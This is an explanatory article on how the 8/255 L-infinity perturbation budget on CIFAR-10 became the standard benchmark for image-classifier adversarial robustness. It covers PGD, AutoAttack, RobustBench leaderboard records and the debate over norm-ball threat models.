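# The 8/255 L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 as the standard test of adversarial robustness

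## Norms, budgets and robust accuracy

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still see the same thing in it. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep the right label under such changes. To measure it, researchers must choose which pictures to use and what kind and size of change to allow the attacker. They usually use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and let the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Most claims that a classifier resists attack rest on this one test, but researchers disagree about how well a good score on it predicts robustness to other kinds and sizes of change.

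### The images and the attacker

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers per image. The files store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, but most papers divide by 255 to put the values between 0 and 1. Papers use both scales, sometimes together. A limit of 8 on the first scale equals 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second.

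Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. An image x′ is adversarial if the classifier gets it wrong and it lies within a small distance ε (epsilon) of a natural image x, under some chosen measure of distance. The limit ε is the attacker's budget. The definition assumes, without checking, that a change this small never alters what the picture shows, so the original label is still correct.

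The distance measure and the budget are part of the threat model, the statement of what an attacker may do and know. In CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker normally knows everything about the model, including its weights. Carlini and colleagues justify this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that nobody should count on the design of a defence staying secret.

### Four ways to measure a change

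Write δ for the perturbation, the list of 3,072 differences between the altered image and the original. A norm turns that list into a single size. The general formula, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write it, is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Suppose an image had only four numbers, and an attacker changed them by 0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0. Then:

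- L0 counts the numbers that changed at all: 2.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes: 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.
- L-infinity is the largest single change: 0.04.

(L-infinity is what the formula tends to as p grows. L0 is really a count that borrows the notation, and on colour images Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels, so a pixel whose red and blue values both change counts once.)

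The choice of norm determines which changes to an image count as small. An L0 limit allows an attacker to change a few pixels drastically, while an L-infinity limit allows changes to every number in the image, but only slight ones.

With a budget of 8/255 in L-infinity, a pixel value of 128 may move anywhere from 120 to 136. A value of 3 may move anywhere from 0 to 11, because pixel values cannot be negative. All 3,072 values in an image may change at once, each in either direction. If values must be whole numbers, an image whose values all lie between 8 and 247 has 17 to the power 3,072 permitted versions, roughly 1 followed by 3,780 zeros.

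An attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 makes a perturbation of size 1.74 in L2 and 96.4 in L1. Researchers commonly set far smaller budgets for those norms on CIFAR-10, such as the 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1 in Croce and Hein (2021), *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*. But an L1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change twelve values from 0 to 1, which the 8/255 limit forbids. None of the three sets of allowed changes, called balls, contains another, so a defence could in principle withstand attacks within one ball and fail against attacks within another.

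### Attack and training as one problem

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the correct labels. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that loop. The standard formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For a training set of n images, it is

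$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, xᵢ for the i-th image, yᵢ for its correct label and δᵢ for the change the attacker makes to the image. The sum and the 1/n average over all the training images. 𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations, in this case every δ whose L-infinity norm is at most 8/255. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

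The inner maximum represents the attacker, who takes the network as fixed and looks for the allowed change that increases the loss most. The outer minimum represents the trainer, who looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, a training program takes a batch of images, attacks each one, and then makes an ordinary training step on the attacked versions. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure when the attack finds the true maximum. Real attacks only approximate it, so the theorem does not strictly apply, as Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) acknowledge in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. They add that adversarial training seems to work well anyway, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

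The usual tool for the inner maximum is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It climbs the loss. The "descent" is on the loss with its sign flipped.) One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where xᵗ is the image after t steps. The gradient ∇ₓL holds one number for each pixel value, which tells the attacker whether raising that value a little would raise or lower the loss. The function sgn throws away everything but the plus or minus sign, α is the step size, and Π pulls the result back inside the budget. Keeping only the sign looks wasteful, but it suits the norm. If the only cap is on the largest single change, the step that promises the most extra loss moves every value by the full amount.

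Pulling an image back within the budget is simple too, because under L-infinity the attacker can clip each value separately. On the 0–255 scale, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the rule as min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}}, where x is the original value and x′ is the proposed value.

For a pixel with value 128, a budget of ε = 8 and a step size of α = 2, PGD usually starts from a random value within the budget, such as 135.

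1. The gradient for this value is positive, so the attack adds 2 and reaches 137. That lies outside the range from 120 to 136, and clipping brings it back to 136.
2. The other 3,071 values have moved as well, so the gradient at the new image may differ. Say it is now negative. The attack subtracts 2 and gets 134, which is inside the range and stays.

Gradients of 0.001 and 50 would both have moved the value by 2. The older fast gradient sign method is the same procedure with a single step of size ε from the original image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio made it iterative in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), moving each value by 1 per step and clipping after every step.

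### From single images to a score

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, state this through distances. For each test image, let δ* be the smallest perturbation, in the chosen norm, that makes the model wrong. Then robust accuracy at budget ε is

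$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\|\delta^{*}(x)\|_p > \varepsilon\,\right]$$

with N the number of test images and **1**[…] equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the share of images whose nearest adversarial example lies outside the budget. An image that the model already gets wrong has a distance of zero and never counts, so ρ(0) is the clean accuracy. Plotting ρ against ε gives the robustness curve, which can only stay level or fall as the budget grows.

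Robust accuracy at a single budget doesn't show whether two models would rank differently at another. In an imaginary test with five images, the distances from each image to the nearest misclassified input are 0, 3, 6, 9 and 14 for model A, in steps of 1/255, and 0, 9, 9, 9 and 10 for model B. Both models have a clean accuracy of 80%. At a budget of 8, A's robust accuracy is 40% and B's is 80%, but at a budget of 12, A's is 20% and B's is 0%.

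*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing scores at a single perturbation budget with robustness curves. A follow-up, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020), showed that the choice of budget and norm can heavily bias single-budget comparisons. It also acknowledged that curves take a great deal of computing for a modern network and a large test set, because they require finding a near-minimal perturbation for every image.

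A curve still covers only one norm, so researchers measure robustness to several with union accuracy, the share of images a network classifies correctly under every attack type in a stated set. This measure is stricter than the average of the separate accuracies and can be lower than the lowest of them. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network by always using whichever of an L-infinity, an L2 and an L1 attack raised the loss most. Its accuracy was 44.9% under L-infinity attacks, 61.7% under L2 and 39.4% under L1, an average of 48.7%. Its union accuracy was 34.9%, because it misclassified some of the images it got right under L1 attacks when they were attacked under one of the other norms.

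Their L-infinity budget was 0.03, or 7.65/255, while *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) used 0.031 and Croce and Hein used exactly 8/255. The differences are slight, but a smaller budget makes the test easier, so scores from the three papers are not strictly comparable.

### Why a measured score is an upper bound

An adversarial example proves that a model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack does not prove that it is, since a better attack might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy counts these failed attacks as successes for the model, so it is at least as high as the true figure, and usually nobody knows by how much. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the public leaderboard of defended models, that computing the true figure is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Mathematical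 certificates give a lower bound, often a very loose one.

PGD can measure a much higher robust accuracy than a model really has. Suppose a network multiplies all its raw output scores by 1,000. Its predictions do not change, but the probability it gives to the correct class now rounds to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to 0, and PGD has no direction to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a similar problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the raw scores by a constant restored the gradient and lowered the measured robustness.

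Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This loss divides gaps between raw scores by other gaps, so rescaling cancels out. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.
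- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the largest loss inside the budget.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and watches the model's output scores.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Results at 8/255 for three published defences, by Mądry and colleagues, Chan and colleagues (2020) and Pang and colleagues (2020), show why one attack is not enough. All figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly.

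| Defence | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

The attacks give nearly the same robust accuracy on the first model. On the third, a tester using only the cross-entropy attack would have reported a robust accuracy of 89% when the actual figure was zero. Across 49 models, on CIFAR-10 and other image sets, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, and the drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

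AutoAttack's robust accuracy figure is still an upper bound, and the method cannot estimate how far that figure is above the true value. Scionis and colleagues built rival ensembles from attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, and tested them on 13 defences for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Over the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, their ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 defences under L-infinity and on 12 under L2.

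An attack's measured strength also depends on the software that implements it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks on CIFAR-10 by how close each came to the best result that any tested attack achieved. APGD, the core of AutoAttack, scored 90.9% in one code library and 26% in another. The paper attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function.

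## How 8/255 on CIFAR-10 became the default

Early papers on adversarial examples used different budgets, some of them very large. In 2015 Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported that a network kept 70% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.7, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues pointed out two years later that a true robust accuracy of 70% is impossible at that budget. An attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn all images the same uniform grey, so a classifier can't tell them apart. The network appeared to reach 70% because it was tested with nothing stronger than the one-step fast gradient sign method.

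The grey-square argument caps L-infinity budgets at 0.5, which is about sixteen times 8/255, and it gives no reason to prefer 8/255 to 4/255 or 16/255.

### The 2017 paper

The 8/255 budget became the default because of the paper in which Mądry and colleagues framed adversarial training as a min-max problem. They wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity between images. They used the L-infinity ball from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's 2014 paper, calling it "a natural notion", and called richer notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future research. They set the budget at 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10. Their budget for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, was nearly ten times as large, at 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, or 76.5 steps.

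*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives no reason for choosing 8/255. The same researchers ran a public contest on the same setting, MadryLab's *cifar10 challenge* (2017), and its page also gives no reason, stating the figure only as a rule.

For CIFAR-10 they used a residual network, a common design for image classifiers, and a second version with layers ten times as wide. During training, PGD started from a random point within the budget and took 7 steps of size 2. These steps cover up to 14 units, enough to move a value from the centre of its allowed range to either edge. For the hardest test they used 20 steps with the same settings, because other choices did not lower accuracy much further. They compared this procedure with ordinary training and with training on one-step attacks. The figures are percentages of the 10,000 test images classified correctly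 at a budget of 8.

| Network | Training images | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | unmodified | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Narrow | one-step attack | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| Wide | unmodified | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Wide | one-step attack | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The networks trained on one-step attacks did better on images altered by those attacks than on clean ones, but they got every image wrong under PGD. Mądry and colleagues explained that a one-step attack makes a very limited set of changes, which a network can learn to recognise without becoming robust to anything else. PGD training avoided this problem and produced resistance to multi-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues contrasted this result with earlier work on ImageNet by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, in which training against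 multi-step attacks had not produced such resistance.

Later work tried to beat the wide network's 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" described the robustness as significant but "still far from satisfactory". PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 percentage points in the narrow network but only 7.9 in the wide one.

They also tested the trained networks against attacks not used in training, with other L-infinity budgets and with L2 perturbations, and published the results mostly as plots. Accuracy at smaller budgets was at least as good as at the training budget, as it must be. The MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply just above the training budget, but the network held up well under L2 attacks, even at a budget of 4.5, where the changes are big enough to confuse people. They did not comment in the text on how the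 CIFAR-10 network did at larger budgets or under L2 attacks.

The good L2 result on MNIST may also partly overstate the network's robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter acts as a threshold, outputting zero for any pixel value below a certain level. This works against an attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.3, because a dark pixel never gets over the threshold. An L2 attacker can concentrate the whole budget on a few pixels and push them over. But the gradient through the filter is zero for every pixel below the threshold, so PGD may miss such attacks.

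### A public target

In July 2017 MadryLab opened its CIFAR-10 network to outside attackers, who were held to the same budget of 8. Each entrant submitted one array of altered versions of all 10,000 test images, and a script checked that the attack was valid and measured the network's accuracy. An L-infinity limit is very easy to check because the script only has to compare each pixel value with its original.

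The organisers kept the network's weights secret for the first five months, so attackers had to build their images on other models. The leaderboard for that phase lists only four entries, all from the organisers, the best of which cut accuracy to 63.39%. The organisers released the weights on 10 December 2017. Their own 20-step PGD attack then cut accuracy to 47.04%, and by August 2018 an entrant, Tianhang Zheng, had lowered it to 44.71%. Two years later, AutoAttack lowered it to 44.04%.

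So three years of work on better attacks took only three points off the original figure, while many other published defences fell to nearly zero. According to Croce and colleagues, it became common practice to test new attacks on this network and one other because the two had withstood so many evaluations. Anyone who wanted to compare results with those for these networks had to use the same budget. MadryLab had hoped for something like this, and wrote on the challenge page that future work on defences might adopt a similar format to make comparisons easier.

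### 0.031 and the dispute over DEEPSEC

The other network came from TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training by Zhang and colleagues with a parameter that trades clean accuracy against robustness. They used a budget of 0.031, which is 8/255 truncated to three decimal places, or 7.905 on the 0–255 scale. If pixel values had to be whole numbers, an attacker could change each one by at most 7 instead of 8. Attacks normally use fractional values, though, so the practical difference is about 1% of the budget.

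RobustBench marks seven entries on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard, including TRADES, as using a budget of 0.031 rather than 8/255 (about 0.0314). Some researchers treat the two numbers as the same. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing framework, gives its default budget as "0.031 (8/255)" and its step size as 0.007 (2/255), although 2/255 is closer to 0.008. People copied 0.031 from earlier code and papers, which is how most of the field got its budget. Someone choosing a budget from evidence about human vision would be unlikely to arrive at that number.

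By the end of the decade the common budgets had become a standard against which researchers judged other tests. Ling and colleagues had built DEEPSEC, a benchmark that ran many attacks against many defences. Nicholas Carlini criticised it, and Croce and colleagues list three of the objections:

- It reported a defence's average accuracy over several attacks instead of its accuracy in the worst case.
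- It tested defences under threat models other than the ones they were trained for.
- It used excessively large perturbations.

The first objection is right, because a real attacker would choose the attack that works. The defence by Chan and colleagues would score 33% if its accuracy were averaged over AutoAttack's four attacks, although its robust accuracy is below 1%.

The other two are harder to settle. An attacker with a large enough budget can change what a picture shows, and then a "wrong" answer from the classifier proves nothing. That is a good reason to set some upper limit, but not a reason to choose the customary one. It is unfair to call a defence broken because it fails at something its makers never promised, but a benchmark that tests each defence only on what it was trained for cannot show whether robustness carries over to anything else. The later benchmark followed Carlini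 on this point.

### RobustBench

Several earlier attempts to keep a public record of defences had fallen short. According to Croce and colleagues, the 2017 and 2018 NeurIPS conference competitions could capture only the best defences up to their deadlines. A site called RobustML collected claims and relied on volunteers to test them, but they did not do so often enough. When only two trusted networks were available per data set, researchers risked tuning their attacks to them.

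Croce and colleagues opened RobustBench in 2020 as a permanent leaderboard with fixed budgets. On CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. On ImageNet the L-infinity budget is 4/255. They justify these values as "thresholds ε established in the literature", chosen so that the true label should stay the same. In that literature, the 8 traces back to a 2017 text with no stated reason for it. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and cite criticism of it.

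Croce and colleagues restricted the ranking to classifiers that in general have non-zero gradients, always give the same answer for the same image, and don't run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Models that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks fail without being more robust, and testing them properly requires an attack designed for the particular model. The ranking therefore leaves out whole families of defences, which Croce and colleagues acknowledge as a possible bias.

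The organisers run AutoAttack on each model, but they also accept results from other attacks and rank models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found, which can change the order. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds an operation to an already trained network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. A version of AutoAttack's main component that replaces the added operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients cut this to 73.10%, and MeanSparse is now second. A 2021 defence built on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when someone attacked it with adversarial images generated using the network it was based on.

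Because everyone uses the same setting, a reader can rank 98 defended models from 2018 to 2024 in a single list. Four of them have clean accuracies of 89% to 94% but robust accuracies between 0 and 1.35%, and two of those four appeared at major conferences. A referee can now catch such a model by running a standard program overnight. Croce and colleagues show how to do this with one line of code, which specifies the data set and the norm but not the budget.

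Researchers can also reuse the trained networks. Croce and colleagues put more than 80 of them in a public collection called the Model Zoo. MeanSparse starts from another group's network, and *Auto-ART* tests ten models from the leaderboard without training any.

Researchers whose defences work quite differently also adopted the settings. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) presents a method that cleans the image before a classifier sees it, and compares that method with others under all of RobustBench's adversarial settings. On CIFAR-10, it beat the second-best method by an average of 0.36 points.

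### Record scores

The table gives the best robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 for each year with a new record. The figures up to 2024 come from RobustBench as of April 2026. Each is the lowest accuracy measured for that model under any attack, dated by the publication date RobustBench lists. In a name like WideResNet-34-10, the first number is the network's depth and the second its width.

| Year | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Network | Images from outside CIFAR-10 |
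|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 | WideResNet-34-10 | none |
| 2019 | 89.69 | 59.53 | WideResNet-28-10 | extra data |
| 2020 | 91.10 | 65.87 | WideResNet-70-16 | extra data |
| 2021 | 92.23 | 66.56 | WideResNet-70-16 | extra data |
| 2023 | 93.27 | 71.07 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |
| 2025 | 95.76 | 74.97 | ViT-L/2 | synthetic |

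The 2018 entry is the network by Mądry and colleagues. The best result from 2022 was 65.79%, below the previous year's record. The 73.71% result comes from a scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues and still topped the leaderboard in April 2026.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reported the 74.97%. It gives the improvement as 3.9 points because it compares the result with 71.07%, which led the leaderboard before Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%. The improvement over 73.71% is 1.26 points. The leaderboard did not include the network in April 2026. The 74.97% was measured with AutoAttack alone, and a further attack can lower a result by more than 1.26 points, as happened with MeanSparse.

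Half of the rise in robust accuracy came in the first year, and much of the rest came from more images and bigger networks. The best leaderboard entry that uses the same WideResNet-34-10 as Mądry and colleagues and lists no outside or synthetic images is a 2022 network with 58.04%. So better training procedures alone added about 14 points. More data and bigger networks, together with whatever the newer procedures gain from them, account for the remaining 16 or so up to the 2024 record.

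Wu and colleagues tested how much the training images matter by training a smaller transformer on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 pictures and pictures generated by a diffusion model. With only real pictures, the network had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack. With nine synthetic pictures for every real one, clean accuracy was 94.40% and robust accuracy was 73.77%. With only synthetic pictures, robust accuracy was still 73.56%.

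Researchers made this progress without having to reconsider the threat model. The 2025 record-holder was tested with the same norm and budget as the 2017 network, so the table shows gains only against L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255.

### The setting in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected every defended model on four of RobustBench's tracks, which gives a rough measure of how concentrated the field is. Of the 186 models, 98 were on the track for 8/255 on CIFAR-10, compared with 38 on the CIFAR-100 track, 30 on the ImageNet track and 20 on the L2 track for CIFAR-10. These counts leave out papers that never submitted a model to the leaderboard. The newest of the 186 models dates from 2024, so RobustBench has been adding few models lately, but researchers still use its settings.

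In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare A3, a small module that rescales the signals inside a network, with seven other add-on defences from 2021 to 2026, all on the same small network, a ResNet-18. They trained their networks at 8/255 with a step size of 2/255, as in 2017, and explain that they kept their settings consistent with prior work to make the comparison fair.

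The comparison shows the value of a standard test, because the results depended heavily on the attack used. A3 raised robust accuracy from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. Two of the older modules, CAS and CIFS, were more robust than the plain network under PGD but less robust under AutoAttack.

Work on certified training also uses 8/255 as a standard budget. Certified training aims to produce a network for which a program can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. The program commonly uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the range it could take, for example 120 to 136, and calculates layer by layer the range every later number in the network could fall in. If the lowest possible score for the right class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, the image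 is certified. The ranges tend to widen at each layer, so the program fails to certify many images on which no attack would succeed. Networks need special training to keep the ranges narrow.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tested on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255 "to align with recent literature". They trained a teacher network with PGD, then trained a second network of the same design to imitate it while keeping the ranges narrow. At 8/255, the teacher had 73.55% clean accuracy and classified 41.99% of images correctly under AutoAttack, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its 1,000-second limit. The second network had 53.69% clean accuracy, and they could certify 35.84% of images. At 2/255, the second network's figures were 79.21% and 65.08%.

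The highest certified accuracy in their comparison at 8/255 is 40.39%, from an earlier network with a specialised architecture. The only provably robust model on the RobustBench leaderboard, from 2020, has 32.24%. Certified accuracy at this budget has therefore risen by about eight points, while the record accuracy under attack has risen by nine since 2020, and the gap between them is still more than 30 points.

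### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on defences usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy, but not what an ordinary network would have scored. To measure the difference, Bunzel subtracted several reference figures from each model's clean accuracy. On the 8/255 track for CIFAR-10, the 98 models average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.50%, so the average shortfall is 12 points, or 5.85 points for the ten most robust models.

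The gaps on the track range from 4.27 points, for an ensemble that includes an adversarially trained network, to 54.77 points, for the provably robust model from 2020, which classifies fewer than half of unmodified images correctly. Wu and colleagues' transformer, which Bunzel did not include, would be 3.74 points below the best ordinary classifier, closer than any of the 98.

Much of the 12-point average gap is unrelated to robustness, because the best ordinary classifier also has a better architecture than most of the defended networks. Bunzel therefore also compared each model with an ordinary network of the same architecture, which reduced the average gap to 7.59 points. More than half of the models had no published figure for an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture, so Bunzel used the figure for a related architecture. Excluding those models gives an average gap of 7.92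 points, so the substitutions made little difference on this track.

The reference accuracy for an ordinary network varies by source. Bunzel takes 96.0% as the accuracy of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, while the ordinarily trained one on RobustBench has 94.78%. The most accurate defended WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard, from 2023, has 93.69%, a loss of either 2.3 or 1.1 points depending on the baseline. Neither baseline accounts for the 10 million synthetic images used to train the defended model, which might also improve an ordinary network.

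The same calculation for the L2 track (budget 0.5) gives an average gap of 3.5 points between defended and ordinary networks with the same architecture. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the gap is 17.47 points. A budget that lowers a good CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy by a few points can lower accuracy far more on images of the same size with finer distinctions between classes.

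## Arguments for and against a fixed norm ball

Mądry and colleagues gave no reason for choosing the number 8, but researchers have argued at length about whether to test classifiers within a norm ball. Supporters say that the ball makes automatic scoring possible, that a model that fails inside it will also fail elsewhere, and that a clearly stated problem is worth studying even if no real attacker behaves that way. Critics doubt that solving this problem helps solve others.

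### Borrowing labels from nearby images

To score a classifier, a tester needs the right answer for every image. The CIFAR-10 test images come with labels, but the altered images an attacker makes do not, and having people label them all is slow and expensive. The usual solution is label propagation, which Goodfellow (2018) explained in the keynote lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. An altered image that is close enough to a labelled one is given the same label, so a program can score any number of attacks without a person looking at the results.

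If the purpose of the norm ball is to supply labels for perturbed images, the budget should be as large as possible without changing what any image shows, because a larger ball covers more of the images an attacker could submit. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that adversarial perturbations should be too small to see. He would like to test classifiers on every possible image, but accepts the ball because nobody has a way to label the images outside it.

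He chose the norm on the same grounds. For the MNIST handwritten digits, he gives the closest pair of differently labelled images under each norm, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The last row of the table compares a 4 with the same image after adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel.

| Pair of images | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7, closest in L0 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
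| 7 and 9, closest in L1 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| 4 and 9, closest in L2 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| 4 and 9, closest in L-infinity | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

Under L2, the noisy 4 is 4.8 from the original, but the closest 4 and 9 are only 2.83 apart. An L2 budget big enough to include the noisy 4 would let an attacker turn some 4s into real 9s, whose inherited labels would be wrong. Under L-infinity, the noise measures 0.3 and the closest pair is 0.76 apart, so a budget of 0.3 includes the noisy 4 but excludes the other digits. According to Goodfellow, this is because an L-infinity attacker cannot concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels, and so cannot completely erase a stroke or draw a new one.

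Which norm does better depends on the kind of change, though, and noise spread evenly over the image suits L-infinity best. Suppose an attacker instead turns one black background pixel white. The digit is as readable as before, but the L-infinity distance is 1.0, more than the 0.76 between the closest 4 and 9. The L2 distance is also 1.0, well below 2.83, so L2 does better here. Goodfellow acknowledges that L0 and L1 can do better in other examples, and says he mostly wants to discourage L2.

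The table also gives only an upper limit on the safe budget, because it compares only digits that people wrote. An attacker might construct a convincing 9 that is closer to a 4 than any 9 in the data set is.

Goodfellow gives no such table for photographs. By his rule, the CIFAR-10 budget would be the largest one that leaves the images' correct labels unchanged. Finding out how far 8/255 is from that limit requires experiments with people.

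A common objection is that norms are bad at measuring how similar two pictures look. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, notes that people barely notice a slight rotation, although it produces a large distance in all the usual norms. Conversely, a small-norm perturbation could remove a few important edges and change what people see. The rotation example hardly weakens Goodfellow's argument, because he isn't trying to model human perception, and a rotated image is just one more image that the test leaves out. The missing edges are a real problem for his argument, because the label inherited from the original image is then wrong.

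Borji would count any altered image as adversarial, including one that has been rotated, scaled or blurred, if the classifier gets it wrong and its true class has not changed. To apply this definition, a tester has to know the true class of every altered image, which is the problem label propagation was meant to avoid. In practice, testers would have to choose changes they trust to preserve the class, such as small rotations, so they would still be using label propagation, but over a different set of neighbours.

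### Whether failure in the ball implies failure elsewhere

Carlini and colleagues call the norm-ball threat model "highly limited" and agree that robustness within it does not imply robustness against realistic attackers. They defend it as a minimum requirement because, they argue, a model that fails within the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models. They therefore consider it useful to work on robustness within the ball.

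If a realistic attacker can make every change in the 8/255 ball, and perhaps others, then it can use any adversarial example found there. The model's robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy against that attacker, and a higher record at 8/255 does not mean that accuracy against the attacker has risen.

An attacker who uploads an image file can set every pixel to any value, but one who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot change individual pixel values in the rest of the photograph by a few steps each. The ceiling argument fails for the sticker attacker, and a model could be robust to stickers while failing completely within the ball.

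Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) trained such a model in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. Their classifier identified ten people from photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. During training, their attack slid a grey rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels over each photograph to find the position that raised the loss most, then ran PGD inside the rectangle with a budget of half the pixel range. They compared this classifier with an ordinary one and with one trained on L-infinity attacks whose budget they doubled in stages from 4/255 to 16/255. The figures are percentages of photographs classified correctly.

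| Training | Unmodified | L-infinity attack at 8/255 | Patch covering 10% of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.94 | 0 | 41.21 |
| L-infinity attacks | 90.64 | 73.62 | 34.38 |
| Rectangles | 98.72 | 0 | 97.83 |

The rectangle-trained network fails the 8/255 test, yet it withstood nearly all the patches. The L-infinity network did slightly worse than the ordinary one against these patches, but better against patches covering 20% of the image (23.54% versus 9.76%).

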